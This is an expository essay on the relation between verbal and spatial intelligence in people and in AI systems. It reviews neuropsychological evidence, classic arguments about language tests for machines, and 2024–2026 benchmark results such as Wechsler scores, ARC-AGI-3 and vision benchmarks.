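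However, a stroke that destroys language areas often damages neighbouring areas too. Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effects of the two kinds of damage in 80 patients with brain injuries. Patients who had lost more of the multiple-demand network had greater deficits in fluid intelligence. Damage to the language network predicted poorer verbal fluency but not poorer fluid intelligence. This seems to me the strongest single reply to Baldo, because the question is which of the two neighbouring systems matters for fluid intelligence.

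The imaging work separates *language*, meaning the decoding and production of sentences, from *reasoning*. It does not show that verbal and spatial thinking are separate, though people often draw that conclusion. A verbal reasoning test needs both language and reasoning, and so does a spatial reasoning test if its instructions are in words. In 2013 Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher gave people seven demanding tasks, including remembering digits and remembering positions in a grid, and found that much the same frontal and parietal areas were more active in nearly all of them. If anything, this counts against a deep split between verbal and spatial reasoning. It fits process overlap theory, in which tests of every kind draw on the same executive processes.

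Christopher and Varley's patients are evidence about the difference between language and reasoning, rather than between verbal and spatial ability. Christopher was poor at matrices as well as construction, and the arithmetic Varley's patients could do isn't especially spatial. Williams syndrome is evidence about verbal and spatial ability, as is the old observation that strokes in the left hemisphere more often take away language, while strokes in the right more often leave people unable to copy a drawing or attend to one side of space.

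There is little evidence from healthy brains on the verbal-spatial split. Johnson and colleagues scanned 45 adults and looked for regions where the amount of tissue correlated with being relatively better at verbal tasks or at mental rotation. People who were relatively better at verbal tasks had more white matter in parts of the left occipital and parietal lobes, and also in the right parietal and frontal lobes. This gives little support to the idea that one hemisphere grows at the other's expense. The sample was small, the statistical threshold was lenient, and Johnson and colleagues called the work exploratory.

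### The same score by different routes

Shepard and Metzler's rotation times rose in a straight line with the angle between two objects, which let researchers measure a mental process and not only a score. The slope of the line is the time a person needs for each extra degree of rotation, separate from the time spent looking at the drawings and pressing the key. In *Ability Factors and Cognitive Processes*, Lansman, Donaldson and colleagues (1982) compared such measures with ordinary ability tests in 91 students at the University of Washington. They also timed the students on two verbal tasks, deciding whether two letters had the same name and whether a sentence such as "plus is above star" matched a picture.

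Students who were fast on one verbal task were also fast on the other, but neither speed was related to how fast they rotated objects. Rotation speed correlated strongly with the spatial factor from the paper tests, and sentence speed correlated with vocabulary and general knowledge. The students had all got into the same university, which weakens the general factor, but the lack of a link between verbal speed and rotation speed is still notable.

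It is less certain what people do during those seconds. Shepard and Metzler's volunteers said they turned the whole object. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter recorded eye movements on the same kind of problem in 1976 and saw people looking back and forth between matching arms of the two figures, more often when the angle was larger. This suggests people rotate the object piece by piece, with some step-by-step checking. That method also makes response time rise in a straight line with angle, so the timings alone can't show which method people use. Lansman and colleagues point out that under all the rival models, the slope of that line reflects how efficiently a person processes the image.

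Other test-takers don't rotate the figures at all. Christian Geiser, Wolfgang Lehmann and Michael Eid (2006) analysed the answers of 1,695 German pupils and students to a standard rotation test. One group did well only on a particular type of item, apparently by comparing features of the figures. If the two end arms are parallel on one object but not on the other, a test-taker can reject the match without rotating either object. This method doesn't work when the wrong answers are mirror images, but not every rotation test uses only such items.

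The clearest demonstration uses the sentence-and-picture task. Lansman and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Colin MacLeod, Earl Hunt and Nancy Mathews in which a sentence was followed by a picture. Most people held the sentence in words, put the picture into words too, and compared the two. A smaller number turned the sentence into a mental image and compared that with the picture. Verbal ability predicted speed among the people who used words, while spatial ability predicted it among those who used an image. The same task therefore tested verbal ability in some people and spatial ability in others, and it was impossible to tell which from the questions or the answers.

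In 2010 Adam Zeman and colleagues described a man, MX, who had suddenly lost the ability to picture things in his mind but still scored normally on standard tests of visual imagery and visual memory. Brain scans and his performance on mental rotation suggested that he had switched to a different strategy.

These findings support the earlier suggestion that test scores understate how differently people think, so verbal and spatial ability may be less closely related than a correlation of .60 implies. Still, a person who gets the right answers by analysis does have a working ability, at least on problems of that type and with enough time. Researchers usually test how far that ability extends by using tight time limits and mirror-image distractors.

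### What a high verbal score shows about a person

If the correlation is .60, as in Project TALENT, someone who scores 130 on a broad verbal battery has an expected spatial score of 118, rather than the 115 given earlier. About one in six people with that verbal score also score at least 130 on spatial ability, and about one in fifteen score below 100.

The score is better evidence of reasoning if the person had ordinary exposure to the language and the test asked for more than word knowledge. Christopher's vocabulary score of 121 would have misled anyone who relied on it. Such cases are very rare, and a similarities or verbal analogies test would probably catch most of them.

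A high verbal score is poor evidence about which of two equally clever people will take to engineering, because the balance between their verbal and spatial abilities is also informative. An unremarkable verbal score rules out very little. The men in Humphreys and colleagues' spatial group averaged only the 64th percentile verbally, yet 10% of them went on to work in physical science or engineering, two and a half times the share among the men with better verbal scores.

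## Two views of what a language test shows about a machine

Psychologists can check what a verbal score shows about people by giving them other tests as well. A language test of an AI system is any test whose questions and answers are in text, as in most standard benchmarks. The debate over what such tests show about machines began before any machine was capable enough to test seriously. Some researchers think a thorough enough language test can show whether a machine has general intelligence. Others think a machine could do very well on such tests and still lack something essential, but they disagree about what.

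### The case for testing in words

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides looks and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant, but the interrogator can still test intellect by asking about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The chess question gives the positions of three pieces in letters and numbers, so even this first language test included a small spatial problem.

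The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the machine has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day, and the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. A machine that had only memorized good sonnets would soon be unable to answer such questions.

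Turing's claims about language were more modest than people often suppose. He thought most of the brain's storage probably holds visual impressions, and that a machine could play the imitation game well with far less, "at any rate against a blind man". He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, as evidence that education doesn't require eyes. But Keller learned her first words by touching things while her teacher spelled their names into her hand, so she didn't learn from words alone. Turing ended by recommending that people try two ways to start building a thinking machine, one by teaching it something abstract such as chess and the other by giving it good sense organs and teaching it English.

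Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Machines took about 25 years longer to reach that level. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. The result settled little, because fooling a stranger for five minutes is much easier than fooling an expert questioner.

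Another argument for language tests is that vocabulary measures *g* in people better than Raven's matrices or mental rotation does. This argument applies poorly to machines because it depends on everyone having had roughly similar exposure to the language. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it can acquire a huge vocabulary without being especially good at inference.

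A better argument is that a test without language is lopsided. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) makes this argument against the best-known wordless test of AI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet left out language so that the puzzles would depend only on the knowledge of objects, numbers, actions and space that nearly everyone has from early childhood.

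Arkoudas and Batzoglou reply that language is also something nearly everyone has, and that Chollet's rule confuses it with learned facts. Their own benchmark is a language test that requires almost no knowledge, because it consists of logic proofs in symbols with no particular meaning. They also point out that the CHC model divides fluid reasoning into deductive, quantitative and inductive parts. Psychologists mostly test deduction with words, and grid puzzles test only induction. Some ideas have no visible form. For example, a thermometer, a clock and a yardstick look nothing alike, so a person has to know what they are for to see that all three are measuring instruments.

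Arkoudas and Batzoglou also argue from fairness. Psychologists developed nonverbal tests partly for people who didn't speak the examiner's language, and by the same reasoning a system with poor vision shouldn't be judged by a picture test. These arguments are persuasive against treating a grid puzzle as *the* measure of intelligence, but they don't show that verbal tests are enough. Leaving spatial tests out of a battery is just as arbitrary as leaving verbal ones out, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept that reasoning about shapes is real reasoning.

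### A problem about points, solved in symbols

Some problems about space can be solved without pictures. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its unreleased models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The conjecture concerns a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* - 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

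Shrinking a grid can produce more pairs of points at distance 1. Any point well inside a large grid has twelve others at a distance of exactly 5, such as those five steps along or three steps along and four up. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs. Using the distance √325 instead gives each point 24 partners, and so about 12*n* pairs. Larger grids allow more partners, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that if the number of pairs is written as *n* to some power, that power must fall towards 1 as *n* grows.

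The model found sets of points for which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that this amount can be .014. For a million points, *n*^.014 is only about 1.2, less than a plain grid achieves, so the advantage appears only in sets too large to draw.

The construction treats each point as a number, so the distance between two points is the size of their difference. Adding a number of size 1 to a point gives another point one unit away. The model replaced the grid with richer number systems in which every number has many coordinates. The construction keeps the numbers whose coordinates all fall within a fixed bound and plots only one coordinate of each in the plane. In these systems, a number that has size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so adding it often gives another number within the bound.

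Each extra dimension multiplies both the number of points and the number of partners per point. If it multiplied the points by 100 and the partners by 2 (invented figures), each point in a set of *n* would have about *n*^.15 partners, because log 2 / log 100 is about .15, and there would be about *n*^1.15 pairs. The hard part is showing that suitable number systems exist in ever more dimensions without the points becoming too sparse, and number theorists had developed the tools for this decades earlier.

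Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, verified the AI model's disproof and gave a shorter one. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, wrote that if a human had submitted the model's proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no program to guide its search for a proof.

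A system working in text can therefore solve a hard problem about the arrangement of points. It did so by moving from pictures to algebra, and part of its written reasoning ends with the remark that "Number fields deserve a closer look". Some people do this on a small scale when they solve a rotation item by comparing features. The disproof is strong evidence of mathematical reasoning, but very little evidence that the model could judge whether a sofa will fit round the bend in a staircase.

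### Fluency and reasoning

Critics of language tests have long argued that a machine could talk well without thinking. In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that would pass Turing's test with "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. All its replies are sensible, but the programmers did all the thinking, so Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

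The obvious objection is that the list would be too long to exist. Block roughly estimates that it would contain 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. That reply works against the definition, but not against someone who treats conversation as *evidence* of intelligence, who only has to rule out machines that could physically exist.

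Block also has a more practical worry. A short list combined with tricks, like those of the 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychiatrist by picking up key words, might do as well as a bored or distracted person. Turing's follow-up questions are the natural defence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, contains a different objection, that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to reveal its lack of intelligence, without anyone looking inside.

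Block's argument also applies beyond language. He extends it to robots by pointing out that an intelligent being's senses could have limited precision, so programmers could in principle list a response to every possible series of sights and sounds. If the argument discredits verbal tests, it discredits paper-folding tests equally.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument specifically about language in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and pose as one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks,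 the octopus has no idea what to do.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve. Their argument depends on this definition and on the premise that text alone contains no such links, so no amount of text can teach those links.

The usual reply is that text carries a good deal of information about the world, because people write about it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They found that its internal activity encoded which squares held which pieces, and that altering this encoding changed the moves it predicted. Many current systems also learn from images and human feedback, so the premise that they learn only from text no longer describes them.

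Bender and Koller argued in an appendix to their paper that no model trained purely on text could complete "three plus five equals". But GPT-3, which OpenAI described a few weeks before the paper appeared at a conference in July 2020, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. Their claim about meaning could still be true, because a correct sum doesn't prove a link to anything outside language. Read that way, though, it no longer implies anything about test scores. Researchers were still divided in 2022, when 51% of the language-processing specialists surveyed by Julian Michael and colleagues agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

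Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2024) drew a more useful distinction, between formal and functional competence, in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. Formal competence is knowing the rules of a language, for instance that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are". Functional competence is using language to do things, which requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, and a sense of what other people know. They based the distinction partly on evidence that the brain's language network does little reasoning. They judged that language models were close to human level in formal competence but uneven in functional competence, which often required extra training or separate tools.

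That judgment has partly held up. The strongest reasoning models do get extra training, practising on problems and receiving rewards for good answers, but the unit distance proof didn't depend on a separate mathematical tool. The distinction also isn't an argument against testing in text, because some language tests, such as writing a proof, measure a good deal of functional competence, while others, such as a grammar quiz, measure little.

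How a test is marked also matters, because marking only the final answer can give credit for unsound reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a 2025 study in which researchers read several models' full solutions to 455 Olympiad-level problems. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its whole solution was sound only 12.5% of the time, and for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 the figure was zero. The best systems have since improved a great deal, as shown by a proof that held up when nine mathematicians checked it. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that even leading models often write a faulty step in a long proof and then reject the same step when they see it alone.

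### Words and space

A machine could reason perfectly in words and still be poor with shapes, as some people are. In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that this follows from the nature of language, which they treat as a compressed record of what people know. Images, maps and recordings preserve things that sentences leave out, and much human knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is never put into sentences. On this view, a system trained only on words never receives most of the information. Browning and LeCun describe such systems as "doomed to a shallow understanding".

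The word "shallow" is hard to test, but LeCun had made a more specific prediction. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. People had evidently written down more about how objects behave than he thought. The failed prediction doesn't refute the broader view, since answering a question about a table is much easier than predicting from a video where a falling cup will land.

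Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a practical version of the argument in a November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*. She called current language models "wordsmiths in the dark". As one example of spatial thinking, she cited James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA by building physical models. She wrote that even leading models that accept images rarely do better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at picturing an object from a new angle. As a remedy, she proposed a "world model", a system trained to generate and predict three-dimensional scenes.

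Li's evidence doesn't quite support Browning and LeCun's explanation. The models she criticized had seen enormous numbers of pictures, so their weakness can't come from learning only from words. It might come from how developers train them on images, or from how the models convert images into input for a language model. Li also co-founded World Labs, a company that builds world models, which is a reason to check her account against independent tests. By late 2026 the strongest systems had closed much, but not all, of the gap she described.

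### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet's objection applies to every fixed test, whether verbal or spatial. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If two chess players have the same rating, but one reached it in a thousand games and the other in ten million, the one who needed fewer games is the better learner. A developer with enough data can train a system to score high on a known type of test, so a high score alone doesn't show intelligence. Chess computers, for example, became world-class without getting any closer to general ability.

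The premise that practice can substitute for ability is right, and it also explains why a vocabulary test means less for a machine than for a person. But there are good replies to the rest of the argument. Someone who wants to know whether a system can do a job usually cares about its skill, however much practice it took. Chollet designed ARC to measure learning rather than skill, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that nobody has shown, as Chollet acknowledged, that ARC scores correlate with *g* or fluid intelligence in people. He also advised comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, yet people routinely use the puzzles to compare humans with language models, which start with very different knowledge. Language models eventually did well enough on the original puzzles that Chollet's team issued a harder set in 2025.

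The unit distance result shows how hard it is to separate learning from knowledge. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine mathematicians, thought a human would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with an unpromising generalization of his grid, and know the relevant number theory. The model had the patience and the knowledge. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if anyone had assembled them to look for one. She also warned that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong.

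Jacob Tsimerman was less inclined to discount the result. He had looked for a counterexample himself and failed, and he noted how tempting it is to call a proof obvious once it is finished. The model can't have memorized the answer, because nobody had found one. Its vast knowledge helped, but it also had to select and combine the right pieces. Applying Chollet's measure would still require us to know how much training that ability took.

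### What divides the two sides

The critics make three separate claims: that fluent language isn't reasoning, that verbal reasoning isn't spatial reasoning, and that skill on a test isn't the ability to learn. Christopher, who knows many languages but has a low matrix score, is an example of fluency without strong reasoning. People with Williams syndrome are much weaker at construction than at reasoning about pictures. Neither case is evidence about how efficiently anyone learns. An AI system that fails at mental rotation may still reason very well in words. A system that rotates shapes accurately may have needed a million examples to learn how. A critic who cites a rotation failure to show that language models can't reason is using evidence for the second claim to support the first.

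Defenders of language tests can accept all three claims as statements of what is possible. They dispute how often machines have some of these abilities without the others. For verbal and spatial ability, that depends on three questions of fact.

One question is whether AI systems' spatial scores really lag behind their verbal ones. A fair comparison needs problems of similar difficulty, ideally the same problem given once in words and once as a picture. Otherwise a low spatial score may only mean that the picture test was harder. The comparison also needs recent systems, since evidence from 2022 or even 2025 can be badly out of date.

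If there is a lag, its cause matters as much as its size. A system that misreads a drawing but reasons correctly from an accurate description has a problem with perception, while one that can't work out what a folded sheet looks like even from an exact description has a problem with spatial reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suspect that perception accounts for much of the trouble. If so, better vision should close most of the gap. Li thinks the models lack an adequate internal representation of space, and if that is right, developers may need to train them quite differently.

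The remaining question is whether the correlations found in humans also hold for AI systems. Krakauer found that AI systems' benchmark scores correlate positively too, but the benchmarks he analysed were all in text, so they can't show whether a model's verbal score predicts its spatial one.

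## How AI systems score on verbal and spatial tests

In 2024, AI systems scored far lower on spatial tests than on verbal ones. By November 2026, the best systems beat most people at one kind of spatial puzzle but still got about half the questions wrong on a visual test that people find easy. Any claim about the gap therefore needs to specify the model and the month.

### 2024: the Wechsler scale

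Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the fourth edition of the Wechsler scale. Four accepted only text. The other six were vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, so only they could attempt the perceptual tests. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and converted the totals using the norms for people in their late twenties.

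The scale is designed for people who can hear and handle objects, so the researchers had to adapt it. They turned the spoken questions into written prompts, which helped the models on the memory tests because a model could see a whole string of digits while repeating it. They kept phrases such as "Listen", and some models replied that they were listening, or that they couldn't hear, instead of doing the task. Block Design needs real blocks, so the researchers replaced it with Figure Weights, which the scale allows. They also left out the processing speed tests, so no model could get a full IQ score.

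The table gives the results for the six vision-language models. People average 100 on the two indexes and 10 on the single tests, which have a standard deviation of 3.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual reasoning | Matrices | Visual puzzles | Figure weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 58 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
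| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 52 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 81 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The lowest possible score on the index is 50, so three of the models were at the bottom of the scale. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above the first percentile, and even its 64-point gap occurred in only about 0.2% of the norming sample.

Claude's 81 came mostly from matrices, where it did about as well as a person at the 25th percentile, and from Figure Weights, where it matched the average person. It scored 2, the same as GPT-4o, on Visual Puzzles, which involves choosing the pieces that fit together into a picture. Visual Puzzles is the only one of the index's three tests that the scale's fifth edition counts as visual-spatial, so the 81 reflects spatial ability less than it appears to. The one model that improved got better at reasoning about pictures, but its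 spatial score stayed near the minimum. A single spatial test is also weak evidence about spatial ability in general.

Every model scored 18 or 19 out of 19 on general knowledge, including Gemini Nano, a small text-only model that Google designed to run on devices. Nano scored 1 on similarities, the lowest of any model on that test, and 89 on verbal comprehension overall. A person with that much knowledge could almost certainly say how a kite and an airplane are alike. In 2024, a model's general knowledge was a poor guide even to its verbal reasoning, let alone its spatial ability.

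A year later the spatial gap was smaller. In August 2025 Zhongang Cai and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and its rivals on eight spatial benchmarks. GPT-5 outscored the other models, but people still beat it comfortably on many kinds of task.

### May 2026: the same algebra in words and in pictures

The Wechsler scores of 141 and 58 aren't directly comparable, because the two indexes contain different problems. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of nine tests with 428 questions, the AIQ Benchmark. The lead researcher of the 2024 study included a matched pair in it, one problem posed both in words and as an image.

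The matched problems come from Figure Weights. In the verbal version of a typical hard problem, three hearts balance a rectangle and a triangle, two rectangles balance two squares and a heart, and three squares balance a heart and a triangle. The question is which of five sets of shapes balances five rectangles. The three scales determine the ratios of the weights but not the weights themselves. If a square weighs 7, then a heart weighs 8, a rectangle 11 and a triangle 13. Five rectangles therefore weigh 55, and the only option that weighs the same is two hearts and three triangles. In the picture version, the model is given drawings of the scales and has to identify and count the shapes before doing the algebra.

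The scores below are for six Gemini models, from oldest to newest. Each version of the algebra test has 39 questions, and guessing would get about 20% of them right.

| Gemini model | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Extra questions right in words | Pattern completion | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46% | 31% | 6 | 29% | 53% |
| 1.5 Pro | 62% | 28% | 13 | 36% | 55% |
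| 2.5 Flash | 87% | 69% | 7 | 53% | 53% |
| 2.5 Pro | 90% | 69% | 8 | 62% | 63% |
| 3.0 Flash | 95% | 92% | 1 | 84% | 69% |
| 3.1 Pro | 97% | 97% | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The paper's abstract stresses a "sharp dissociation" between the two formats and says that reasoning matured far faster in words. That fits the first four models but not the last two. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one question in each version, and from the oldest model to the newest, the picture score rose by 67 points and the word score by 51. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects a limit in how such models are built, which more training alone may not overcome, but the scores in their table make that hard to believe for this task.

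The test has only 39 questions, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro's margin of error ran from 77% to 97% in words and from 54% to 82% in pictures, so even a gap of eight questions could partly be luck. When both scores reach 38 out of 39, there is almost no room for a difference to show. Harder tests might show a gap again.

The two balance-scale tests also measure little spatial ability, because balancing a scale doesn't require turning or folding anything. The same is largely true of the other two picture tests. Pattern completion is modeled on the matrix tests, and anomaly detection involves finding what is missing from a scene. The new benchmark has no counterpart to Visual Puzzles, the test on which every model did worst or nearly worst in 2024. It measures how well a model sees and reasons about pictures. The accompanying vocabulary test was easy for the models, and the weakest Gemini model scored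 96%.

The newest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had the most room to improve on anomaly detection and pattern completion. To test anomaly detection, the researchers made pictures with an image generator and removed something essential from each one in Photoshop. Gemini 3.1 Pro found what was missing 80% of the time. The abstract calls this kind of skill "largely stagnant", which was true up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the score then rose from 53% to 80% over the next three models. The benchmark has no human baseline, so it is impossible to say how good 80% is. Many people might miss some of the removals.

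### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with 97% on the picture algebra, scored 0.4% on a new set of games, the third version of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each of the 135 games takes place on a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on cells. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a lesson. A player might learn that one key rotates an object, then that the rotation decides which side picks up paint, and then that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner. Like Chollet's original puzzles, the games use no words and rely on ideas such as objects staying in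 one piece, inside and outside, rotation, symmetry and gravity.

The score rewards learning quickly. For each level, it is the number of actions a typical successful person took divided by the number the model took, squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later, harder levels count for more. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the lowest possible score for finishing a level is 4%. The best total at the launch was 0.5%, which means that the model had finished at most about an eighth of the levels, after weighting.

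Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1% through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and that the models often noticed what a key did without working out why it mattered. Scores then rose very fast. The later figures here are from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
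| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

This was never true of AI systems in general. xAI's Grok 4.7 got 10% in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 3% in October, and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 6% the same month. All three had scored between 61% and 78% on the previous version of the test, which kept Chollet's original puzzle format. Skill at those puzzles evidently didn't guarantee much skill at the games.

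### Two harnesses, two very different scores

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model the board, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

In July, OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to reconstruct its earlier reasoning each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize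 replied that its official scores use one standard setup, with no company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

By September ARC Prize was reporting both. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results at each level of reasoning effort:

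| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra needed little reasoning before each move. Under the Standard harness, it did much worse however much reasoning it did, and cost more to run.

The Standard harness is a bit like replacing a chess player after every move with someone who has only the last player's notes. People taking the test kept their memories, so the Provider Adapter score is fairer to compare with theirs. The Standard score is better for ranking different companies' models under identical conditions. The *Results* page doesn't list the harness used for each figure, but its GPT-6 entry matches the Provider Adapter run, and the other high scores in the earlier table may well come from that harness too.

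ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two testers, usually out of about ten, finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, testers finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while two of fourteen solved another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for each game that a person attempted.

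OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. The foundation thinks something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code correctly in its reasoning without being told it. For the third version, the foundation kept 110 games private and designed them to be unlike the public ones. This makes simple memorizing very unlikely, but Astra could still have practised heavily on games of the same general type. Under Chollet's own definition of intelligence, that practice would count against the score.

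The more important caveat about spatial ability is that an AI system gets each board as text, a list of what is in each of 4,096 cells, and answers in text, while a person sees a coloured picture. By the usual definition, this makes ARC-AGI-3 a language test when a machine takes it. Astra's score shows that it can learn how objects move, turn and block one another on a flat board when it has an exact description, which it condensed into its own shorthand. This is a spatial achievement, and a much harder one than solving a text problem about pushing an object across a table. The score doesn't show whether Astra can look at a photograph of a staircase and judge whether a sofa will fit round it.

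### Autumn 2026: pictures and real scenes

Three studies from the autumn did give models pictures. In September, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose models on 55 existing benchmarks. It compared their results with people's scores where the benchmarks report them, and otherwise with those of the best specialized or earlier models. On the spatial tasks, higher is better except in the last two rows, which measure error.

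| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Next best of the six | People | Specialized or earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in flat images | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 | |
| Reasoning about 3D scenes and several views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 | |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 63.1 | 95.0 | 46.5 |
| Estimating distance from the camera (error) | 0.63 | 0.82 | | 0.44 |
| Rebuilding a 3D shape from photographs (error) | 1.40 | 1.72 | | 0.61 |

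Astra is level with people on flat images. A 0.2-point lead is not meaningful, especially as the human scores come from different groups tested by different researchers. Astra is a few points behind people on 3D scenes and well behind on finding objects in them, though it is far better at this than the previous best model. Its results are weakest when the answer has to be a measurement. In rebuilding a 3D shape, its error was about 2.3 times that of a model made for the job. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that Astra is better at understanding what is in a picture than at measuring it precisely, and the scores support this.

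Astra was also unusual, because the other leading models in September were clearly worse than people on 3D scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.8, and the other four scored between 75 and 77.

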